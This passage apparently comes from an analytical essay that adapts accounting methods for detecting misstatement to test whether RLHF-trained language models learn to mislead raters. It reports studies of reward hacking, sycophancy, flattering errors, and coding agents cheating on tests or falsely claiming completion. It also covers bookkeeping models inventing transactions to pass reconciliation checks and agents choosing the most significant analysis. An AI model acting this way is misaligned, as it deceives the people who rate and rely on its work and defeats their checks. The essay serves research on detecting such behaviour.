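Optimized misleading is error that persists or grows because it wins raters' approval. Suppose the workshop's manager asks a language model to summarize a 400-page file on the building's lease. According to the summary, the workshop can leave after three years, but the correct figure is five.

This is an ordinary error if the system misread a smudged 5 as a 3 and would have done so whatever the raters preferred. It is optimized misleading if raters gave better scores to summaries with a definite date than to summaries with a note that the page was illegible, and training therefore made definite dates more common. Either cause could produce the same summary. In principle, a developer could tell which cause was responsible by training the same system again with raters who know the right answers. If the error became much rarer, the original ratings had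 probably reinforced it.

Lying is usually defined as asserting something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. The wrong date is therefore a lie only if the system had worked out that the answer was five, or that it could not tell, and gave three anyway. Optimized misleading does not require the system to know either of these things, though training could reward lies too.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely on its own) as scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A system whose wrong dates survive training because raters like definite answers need not have such an objective.

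### Removing the errors that raters catch

Errors can become concentrated in hard-to-check claims even if training only removes errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in claims that raters can easily check and 100 in claims that they can't. Raters give low scores to answers in which they catch errors, and training on those scores removes 80 percent of the errors in the first group and 20 percent in the second. That leaves 20 errors in checkable claims and 80 in hard-to-check ones. The hard-to-check share has risen from 50 to 80 percent, although the total number of errors has halved.

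If a second round of training removes the same proportions, 4 easy-to-check and 64 hard-to-check errors remain, so the hard-to-check share is 94 percent. Anyone who looked only at that share would think the system was getting worse, even though it was making fewer errors of both kinds. Auditing also raises the hard-to-check share of honest errors in published accounts, as the earlier comparison of cash and estimates showed.

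Removing errors through training can also leave mostly those that favor the system. Suppose that 50 of the 100 hard-to-check errors make an answer look better, like the definite date, and 50 make it look worse, like a false statement that the file doesn't mention a date. A rater who can't check either may still mark down the unhelpful answer. If a round of training removes 10 percent of the flattering errors and 30 percent of the unflattering ones, 45 and 35 remain. After ten such rounds, only about 19 of the 100 errors are left, but more than 90 percent of them are flattering. In company accounts, the direction of errors was a better clue to intent than their location, but training on ratings can leave errors that mostly favor the system without any intent.

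Training can also add errors, if raters like them. The same hard-to-check share can then describe a very different system:

| | Errors in checkable claims | Errors in hard-to-check claims | Hard-to-check share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After training that removes errors raters catch | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| After training that adds persuasive errors | 100 | 400 | 80% |

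The first kind of training reduces the total number of errors from 200 to 100, and the second raises it to 500. A researcher therefore needs counts of errors as well as proportions, as with displacement in company accounts.

### When approval makes an error grow

Whether training removes or adds an error depends on how raters treat the alternatives. In a simplified version of RLHF, each round of training keeps answers in proportion to how often raters approve them:

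new share = old share × approval rate for that kind of answer ÷ average approval rate

A type of error therefore grows whenever it wins more approval than the average answer. With invented figures:

| Kind of answer | Approval rate | Share at first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50.0% | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 30.0% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
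| Wrong but convincing | 80% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Accuracy improves in both rounds. Convincing errors become more common in the first round because raters approve them 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the average answer. Once the obvious errors are nearly gone, the average approval rate rises to about 84 percent, so convincing errors start to become less common. If training continued long enough, correct answers would replace them.

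If raters approved convincing errors 95 percent of the time, those errors would become more common relative to correct answers in every round of training. So the long-term danger depends on whether raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one, which is a stronger condition than failing to notice that it is wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes research by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful and more likely to agree with users.

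### The argument from the AI Security Institute

A paper by Bowkis and Buhl of the UK's AI Security Institute examines a proposal to have AI agents take over more and more of the research on keeping later AI systems safe. They assume the agents are not scheming and ask whether the research could still mislead the people who rely on it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behavior elsewhere. Training on human feedback makes research look correct to human judges, but on tasks like these an answer can look correct and be wrong. The researchers conclude that agents' remaining mistakes will be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch", and that further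 training could make them increasingly hard to find.

The paper argues that errors concentrate where raters cannot check, but it does not count errors in easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims, before or after training. It cites two developers' figures on current systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. These figures suggest that behavior gets worse when tasks get harder, but they are not evidence that errors collect where reviewers are weakest. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

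Training that removes the errors raters catch plausibly leaves a larger share of the remaining errors where raters can't check, since this requires little more than raters catching some errors more often than others. But the number of undetected errors matters more to readers of safety research, and removing errors can't by itself increase that number. How AI systems compare with human researchers is also uncertain, because researchers too write for reviewers and learn which mistakes get a paper rejected.

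Bowkis and colleagues reply that training optimizes agents' work for approval more strongly. They add that agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Copies of one agent also share their training, so their mistakes may be related. Ten papers by such copies are much weaker evidence than they look, as are ten estimates from one optimistic manager.

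### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used small models that are now several years old, so their results are best treated as historical evidence.

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The system chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answer in both tasks because people working without a time limit had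 already answered the reading questions and written an average of 34 tests for each program.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about these passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two systems. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, their evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

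Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the system before or after RLHF:

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

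Approval rose but correctness barely changed. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS (reported in the paper as percentages). Wen and colleagues calculated these increases only from questions that both versions of the system had answered wrongly, so a change in which questions the system got wrong can't explain them. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

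Before RLHF, the system's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. After RLHF, the arguments were more coherent and used invented or selective evidence that evaluators found convincing. The incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the original tests. The earlier version passed 58.3 percent, but it had usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

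Wen and colleagues also trained systems on actual correctness to see whether the flawed reward was responsible. Those systems became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This is close to the comparison that the definition of optimized misleading requires, because it changes what the training rewards.

The experiment suggests that training made wrong answers harder to reject. It did not sort claims by how hard they were to check, so it can't show that errors moved from one kind of claim to another. In company accounts, how easy an item is to check depends largely on the kind of item, though managers can make checking harder with hidden side deals or obscure reports. A language model writes the text that the rater has to check, so training can make its answers to the same question easier or harder to verify.

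Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. Their detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model. That model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, or the detector may have missed one, so the result doesn't rule out lying.

### Faults in the experiment, and later evidence

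Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2025). In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the system's argument, but not the story. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time. The language model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model had no story to check it against, so training could reward little besides a better-sounding argument.

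The researchers then reran the training with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it was about 50 percent after training in the original experiment. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined here as a rising score with falling accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and reward hacking did not return, so the missing text wasn't enough to produce it. Their definition may also be too narrow for this case. A system that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose, so it could learn to defend its guesses more persuasively without becoming less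 accurate.

The researchers who re-examined the work of Wen's team tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work without the full context. This is a reasonable defense of using a reward model that isn't given the story, since a rater with three minutes can't read all of it, but a weaker defense of asking the language model about pages it never received.

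The rise of 24 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how much RLHF misleads people when developers set it up properly. Together, the two studies suggest that training can greatly increase accuracy when the system has access to the answer and the reward model can check it. Neither study shows how people would rate the corrected system's remaining errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's responses before and after RLHF on the Marketplace benchmark. After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. This supports the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language, though an unverified claim may still be true.

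*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a related behavior, in which a model pretends to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately useless answer. Models trained only on examples did this slightly more often than models also trained on people's preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The comparison included only a handful of models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

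In at least one well-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that such problems have occurred in commercial products, but attribute them to training on feedback from users rather than on the judgments of paid raters. A user may reward an answer for being pleasant, while a rater has at least been told to judge its quality. None of these results compares errors in easy-to-check claims with errors in hard-to-check ones, so they don't show whether errors concentrate in the hard-to-check claims, as Bowkis and colleagues predict.

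### Language models that keep the books

In 2025 Penrose, a New York company, published AccountingBench, which gave language models the manager's task of closing the monthly accounts of a real software company, using a year of financial records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of a human accountant's after the first month, but that errors compounded over time until the balances were more than 15 percent off, or about half a million dollars.

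The models still kept passing checks meant to confirm that the books agreed with outside records. Readers discussing the report on frontpage, a technology news site, quote Penrose's explanation that the models could beat the checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

The model responded to a check by inventing a transaction that made the accounts balance but left them wrong. This is harder to interpret than the same act by a human bookkeeper. No human rater scored these books during training, so the result doesn't show that ratings caused the false entries. Training on other tasks may have rewarded the models for passing checks by any available means, or the models may have become confused by their earlier mistakes. Also, no one obviously benefits from the 15 percent discrepancy.

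Another benchmark shows how closely ordinary error can resemble this pattern. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether models can turn business documents into correct accounting entries. In one set of tests, 52 percent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Anyone who checked only the totals would have missed these errors. Stronger instructions about citations reduced the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the errors to the models' difficulty in telling similar documents apart. The main objection to premise 2, that hard-to-check work is often just hard, therefore applies to AI bookkeepers too.

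ERP News reports a similar contrast from a 2026 benchmark. Models classified transactions and made journal entries with more than 90 percent accuracy, but did much worse on the month-end close, a task that combines many such steps. An honest baseline for an AI bookkeeper would therefore have to allow for more errors in complicated work, even if training had never rewarded a misleading answer.

### Where the comparison with managers holds

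The method of inferring intent from where errors occur was designed for people. Managers have knowledge and desires, fear punishment and think about auditors, and a trained model has only a partial counterpart to each of these.

A manager who records an allowance of 2 often has the cafés' payment records and knows that 5 is more realistic. A language model may have no better figure internally than the one it gives, as with the questions about missing pages in Wen's experiment. In other cases it seems to have had one. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, which tests 2026 models, describes a model correctly identifying a discrepancy early in a task and then omitting or contradicting it in the final entry. This would be strong evidence of concealment in a manager, but a model may only have lost track of its earlier finding. The difference matters a great deal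 when judging whether the model lied, but not when judging whether its answer is a case of optimized misleading.

Managers' motives, such as a bonus or a loan condition, exist before they falsify anything. Approval can shape a language model's answers during training even if the model doesn't want approval, and the model may receive no more scores after training ends. But a developer who has kept the reward model can give it a correct answer and an incorrect one and see which scores higher. Premise 3, that the reporter gains from the errors, is therefore easier to test for an AI system than for a company, as long as the researcher also considers other rewards used in training, such as automatic tests of programs.

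The two differ most in punishment. Suppose a manager gains 3 from a misstatement that escapes notice but loses 20 if the auditor finds it. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected gain is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so a manager who weighs them up will report honestly. In the earlier example of training, raters also caught convincing errors 20 percent of the time, yet those errors became more common in the first round because the average answer scored lower. So a check strong enough to deter a manager can be too weak to remove the same error from a trained system.

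Developers could imitate the manager's penalty by giving an error a very low score whenever a rater catches it. That would discourage errors that raters catch only occasionally, but not those they never catch. Researchers also can't assume that a system will stop misleading people just because someone has announced a check. The Danish taxpayers changed their returns after receiving a letter, before any audit, but a model will respond to a warning only if its training has made it responsive to such warnings, and Penrose's instructions evidently weren't enough.

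Managers can also plan around a particular checker. In an imagined conversation in the Journal of Accountancy, executives reject one fraud after another because the auditors might telephone the customers or examine the government contracts. In a similar real case at Satyam Computer Services, an Indian technology company, people with special access to the accounting system recorded false invoices in a way that hid them from the managers who would have questioned them, according to the Journal.

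Training can produce results that look just as carefully planned. The programs in Wen's experiment passed tests that evaluators wrote after training had ended. Those tests were probably similar to the simple ones that had earned the system rewards. Training had already made programs that fail simple tests less common, so the system didn't need to predict what an evaluator would check.

The two mechanisms predict different timing when a check changes. A manager who learns about a new audit procedure in November can move a misstatement before December. If ratings alone have shaped a model's errors, the errors should stay where they are until developers retrain the model with the new check in place. If the errors move as soon as the model's instructions mention the check, the model must be using that information. Past approval of those particular errors could not explain the change on its own,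 though the change wouldn't establish that the model meant to deceive anyone.

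## Tests of AI systems built on the accounting methods

Accounting researchers can't observe the same manager in the same year both with and without a bonus, but AI researchers can make a close equivalent of this comparison. They can train two copies of a model from the same starting point, change only what the training rewards, and give both copies the same questions. Each copy, trained with its own kind of reward, is called a training arm. Researchers can also choose questions whose answers they already know and repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows.

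Most of the accounting methods have a counterpart that uses these advantages, and researchers have already run parts of several, usually for other purposes:

| Accounting method | Counterpart for an AI system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accounts by verifiability | Plant errors and count how many raters catch | Run, but not to sort claims for a training experiment |
| Honest baseline | Train a second copy on correct answers | Run for accuracy, not for errors by type of claim |
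| Direction of errors | Compare errors that flatter an answer with errors that hurt it | Run on small models |
| Motive | Change what the training or the instructions favor | Run |
| Bunching at a target | Look for results just past a pass mark | Proposal, though related tests of computer code exist |
| Change in checking | Retrain with raters who can check more | Run for overall usefulness; the test for displacement is a proposal |
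| Reversal | None | |

### Planted errors and catch rates

As with company accounts, researchers have to rank claims by how hard they are to check before looking at where the errors are. Planting errors for this purpose is much easier in an AI system's answers than in a real company's books. A researcher can take a correct summary of the workshop's lease, change the exit date from five years to three, mix it with unaltered summaries and count how many raters object:

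catch rate = planted errors that raters flag ÷ planted errors that raters see

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether 12 experts would notice errors planted in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and kept 26 changes that a viewer could verify from the video. The experts knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They flagged the planted errors 44 percent of the time and correct scores 10 percent of the time. The rate for correct scores is needed because an expert who flagged every score would catch every planted error.

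The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 percent for two-point errors to 55 percent for four-point errors. So a researcher who plants large errors in lease dates and small ones in repair costs will conclude that dates are easier to check, even if they aren't. The experts also caught 51 percent of scores that were too generous but only 40 percent of those that were too harsh. If that difference is real, training on these experts' ratings would remove overly generous scores faster, and the remaining errors would lean toward harshness. But only 9 of the planted errors were too generous and 17 too harsh, so the difference may be chance.

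Experts often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised their own scores in 21 percent of cases when the system's score was a planted error, and in 17 percent when it was correct. Training depends only on the scores raters give, so researchers who want to predict its effects should measure how much a planted error lowers an answer's rating.

Catch rates also depend on the checker and on how subtle the planted errors are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI systems review them. His first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so he wrote subtler ones, some of which involved deleting text. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One of these removed a paper's statement that it had reported all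 its measures. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments.

Catch rates can help correct the kind of distortion found in the SEC's files, where accounts that are hard to check may look clean because nobody finds their errors:

estimated errors = errors that raters found ÷ catch rate

If raters find 12 wrong dates and 12 wrong repair costs in a model's answers, but catch 60 percent of planted date errors and only 10 percent of planted cost errors, the answers probably contained about 20 wrong dates and 120 wrong costs. Litvak suggests a similar correction and notes that it fails for errors that nobody catches. This kind of correction also assumes that a model's own errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. That may be false after training on ratings, since Wen and colleagues found that such training made wrong answers more convincing.

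All these methods need questions that raters find hard but whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, so the expert supplies the answers and the non-expert acts as the rater. The other is finished research too recent for the model to have seen. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them, which would show what kinds of error each review method misses.

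### An honest baseline

The closest equivalent to an honest manager is a copy of the model that was rewarded in training only for correct answers. This copy will still make mistakes, probably more on hard questions, and those mistakes are the baseline.

This baseline takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish the right answer for every file that a rater would only skim. It can also fail much as the accrual models did, by counting an innocent difference as manipulation. The copy trained on ratings may make extra mistakes simply because hasty ratings teach a model less about leases than correct answers do.

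When the task is data analysis, researchers can build a baseline into the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested AI agents on data in which the explanatory variable had little or no connection with the outcome, so a confident "yes" was nearly always a false alarm. Accounting researchers did much the same when they tested their models on random samples of companies. In most of the false alarms, the agent misread a high p-value as strong evidence, when it means the opposite, or tried several statistical models and relied on the most significant one, or did both. Misreading a p-value is incompetence, but choosing the most significant model looks more like a manager choosing the most flattering estimate. Data with nothing to find can reveal only false alarms, so researchers also need data with real effects to see whether an agent misses effects as often as it invents them.

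The normal spread of results is another baseline. Teams of people who test the same hypothesis on the same data often reach conflicting conclusions, but such studies take months to organize. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) showed that AI analysts can reproduce a similar spread with much less effort. A researcher can then check whether a surprising result falls outside that spread. As with comparisons within an industry, this won't reveal a bias that all the analysts share.

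### A worked example with two training arms

Suppose researchers have a model summarize leases and know the truth of 2,000 claims that it makes. They have used planted errors to sort these into 1,000 that raters can check and 1,000 that are hard to check. They then train one copy of the model on raters' scores and another on correct answers. The figures are invented, and favorable errors are those that make an answer look better:

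| | Before training | After training on ratings | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in checkable claims | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors in hard-to-check claims | 200 | 240 | 170 |
| Favorable errors among these | 100 | 180 | 85 |
| Unfavorable errors among these | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Hard-to-check share of all errors | 67% | 83% | 77% |

The share of errors that are hard to check rises from 67 to 83 percent after training on ratings. It also rises to 77 percent in the copy trained on correct answers, because both kinds of training remove checkable errors faster than hard-to-check ones. A researcher without the second copy might attribute the whole increase to the ratings and take it as evidence that errors have gathered where raters can't see them.

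The error rates are more informative. The copy trained on ratings gets 24 percent of hard-to-check claims wrong, and the other copy gets 17 percent wrong. If every claim is independent, the standard error of this 7-point gap is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,000 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 1,000) = 0.018

The gap is therefore about 3.9 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. Raters could not notice it, because each copy makes 50 errors in the claims that raters can check.

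The direction of the errors is even stronger evidence. The copy trained on ratings makes 95 additional favorable errors and 25 fewer unfavorable ones than the other copy, and ordinary difficulty would not explain changes in opposite directions.

The direction of the errors also helps answer the objection that a model learns less from ratings. Researchers could train a third copy on the correct answers, adding as many random mistakes to the scores as raters make. If this copy also made 240 hard-to-check errors, split evenly between favorable and unfavorable, noise in the ratings could explain the 7-point gap but not why 180 of the first copy's errors were favorable.

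### Clustered claims and repeated training

The figure of 3.9 standard errors is too optimistic, because claims about the same lease aren't independent. A model that misreads one badly scanned page may get several claims wrong. If the hard-to-check claims come from 100 leases with 10 claims each, the variance grows by this factor:

1 + (claims per lease − 1) × correlation between errors in the same lease

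With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points, so the gap is only 2.3 standard errors. Comparing the two copies lease by lease would recover some of the lost precision, because a bad scan affects both copies equally.

Training involves chance as well, for instance in the order in which a model sees its examples. Suppose that repeating the same training changes the hard-to-check error rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows what this does to the 7-point gap. It assumes, a little pessimistically, that extra training runs tested on the same leases don't reduce the sampling error from the claims:

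| Sources of variation included | Standard error, in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Claims clustered by lease | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Clustered claims, one training run per arm | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Clustered claims, five training runs per arm | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With one run per arm, the result is no longer convincing. Even with a million claims, the variation between runs would leave a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The researchers would measure the difference between two particular models very precisely, without knowing how much of it came from the kind of reward.

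A researcher who can rerun an experiment overnight can also keep changing the questions until a gap appears. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this doesn't work well with a language model that is already available, because the researcher can try out the analysis before registering it. As the title suggests, the researcher could instead register a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

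### Which way the errors lean

To measure the direction of errors, researchers need to control what is true and leave equal room for errors in both directions. *Machine Bullshit* comes close. In its online-shopping scenarios, a shopper wants a particular feature, such as a high-resolution screen, and asks an AI assistant about the cheapest product. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. Another language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

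For the model Llama-3-8b, the published percentages imply these averages over the three versions:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was better than the information supported | 19.7% | 52.9% |
| Claim was worse than the information supported | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Favorable share of all errors | 67% | 95% |

Favorable errors rose and unfavorable ones fell, as in the worked example but much more sharply. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 84.5 percent of the time after training, up from 20.9 percent. When its information said the feature was missing, it still made that claim 67.9 percent of the time, up from 11.8 percent. A baseline is necessary because two thirds of the errors in the table were already favorable before this training. A researcher who expected an honest model's errors to split evenly would have suspected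 the original model too.

The researchers also compared the assistant's claims with what it seemed to believe. They asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice format and took the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training, and the researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This resembles finding the café's payment records in the manager's desk. But the multiple-choice answer is also an output of the model, so training could change it.

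The index can also miss moderate exaggeration. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it calls a statement true whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is then about 0.13. If the model lowers that threshold to 0.3, it calls a fifth of all statements true while believing them more likely false than true, yet the index rises only to 0.21. A count of favorable and unfavorable errors would show the change more clearly.

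These results depend on how the models were trained. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained them in *RLHS* using a larger language model in place of human raters, so the figures show how simulated approval can affect small models that are now old. The uncertainty ranges in *Machine Bullshit* come from five rounds of evaluation rather than repeated training.

Where no correct answer exists, researchers can use people's answers for comparison. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 recent models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. This suggests that the models lean toward flattery, but it doesn't measure their error exactly, because the people could have been too harsh.

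### Testing a motive

AI researchers can create a motive instead of finding one in a loan contract or bonus plan. They can do this directly by changing what the training rewards, as in the two training arms. They can also change the instructions, which takes fewer resources.

*Machine Bullshit* includes such a test, in which the assistant had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own commercial interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. This shows that the models responded to a conflict of interest, but not that training on ratings had given them a motive of their own. Because the test required them to serve the institution, it provides little evidence about how they would behave without that requirement.

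A motive can also change an AI agent's conclusion without much changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told AI agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the one that best supported a hypothesis. Over 20 runs per condition, the estimates barely moved, but one agent's written verdict flipped. In one run, that agent relaxed the threshold for significance and accepted a p-value of 0.10. Another agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant, a rule it used in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1. That increase could be due to chance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.18. Still, a researcher who checked only the estimates would have missed the instruction's effect on the verdicts.

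### Bunching at a pass mark

The gap at zero profit was hard to interpret because nobody knew exactly how honest profits would be distributed. The baseline can be much better when results are judged against a statistical threshold, because if there is no effect and an agent runs one correct test, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Out of 1,000 such analyses, about 10 should have a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, and about 10 between 0.05 and 0.06.

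Suppose instead that an agent tries up to five independent analyses of each set of data. It might stop at the first p-value below 0.05, or run all five and report the lowest. The expected results are quite different:

| Method | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.06 | All below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct test | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Stop at the first result below 0.05, or report the last | 45 | 8 | 226 |
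| Report the lowest of five | 42 | 40 | 226 |

Both ways of choosing a result produce 226 false discoveries, but only the agent that stops at 0.05 leaves a gap at that threshold, so a bunching test would miss the other agent. Researchers should therefore count all the false discoveries as well as those near the threshold. They could also tell the agent in some runs that the threshold is 0.01. If the gap moved to 0.01, a quirk of the data would be an unlikely explanation.

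This exact test is only a proposal, but the behavior it is meant to detect seems to exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites earlier findings that AI research systems often choose analyses because they give significant results, without being told to. Incompetence is again a rival explanation. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme data points but still used an ordinary linear regression, which showed a highly significant relationship where a rank-based test found none. An agent that often makes this mistake will report too many small p-values, but there is no particular reason for them to cluster just below 0.05.

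Computer code also has a pass mark if developers accept any program that passes a set of tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how AI coding agents performed on tests they could see and tests they could not. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, and even the strongest did somewhat worse. This comparison of checked and unchecked work shows that the visible tests made programs look better than they were. But the gap was smaller for more capable models, so much of it may come from a lack of skill.

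*Countdown-Code* (2026) also makes the point that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence that the model gamed the tests. The study used a separate monitor to check the code for values copied from the visible tests, or for fixed answers that would pass them without solving the problem. In accounting terms, the hidden tests reveal the misstatement, and the copied values are more like a forged invoice.

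### Changing what raters can check

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment that varied how AI shopping assistants were checked and little else. They trained the assistants on feedback from a simulated rater. In one arm, the rater judged the assistant right after the conversation. In another, called partial hindsight, the rater first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. The researchers scored each outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had it, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid.

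They then tested two of the resulting models on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two models about equally. Their ratings differed only after they learned what they had bought. Because the arms of the experiment differed in what the rater knew, this is good evidence that optimization produced the misleading behavior, at least with simulated raters.

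The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value for the outcome score, 4 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to a difference of about 5.6 standard errors, assuming the 100 people who used each model were independent. But there were only 10 shopping scenarios, and the researchers had prepared the assistants' answers in advance, so the 10 people who used the same model in the same scenario received answers from the same small set. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the difference would be about 2.9 standard errors. That is still reasonable evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

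The experiment also can't measure displacement because, like the Danish letters, it tightened the check on everything that mattered and left no obvious place for errors to move. A test closer to the Ecuadorian revenue notices would give raters page references for lease dates but not for repair costs, retrain the model and count the errors in both. Suppose favorable errors in dates fell from 60 to 20 while those in repair costs rose from 60 to 70. The displacement rate would be 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

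This test is a proposal. It needs another copy of the model that gets the same amount of extra training with the old checks, because the additional errors in repair costs might otherwise come from the longer training. Researchers should also count unfavorable errors. If the model has merely become worse at repair costs by concentrating on dates, those errors should increase too. A system that anticipates the test could change the pattern, for example by avoiding favorable errors whenever it expects researchers to count them.

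### Why reversal doesn't carry over

Reversal has no clear counterpart in text, because text isn't bound by double entry, the system in which every entry in the accounts has to balance. An allowance for bad debts that is too low has to reduce profit later, but if a model gives the wrong exit date for a lease, nothing forces its next answer to be wrong in the opposite direction. The model can repeat the date, correct it or never mention the lease again.

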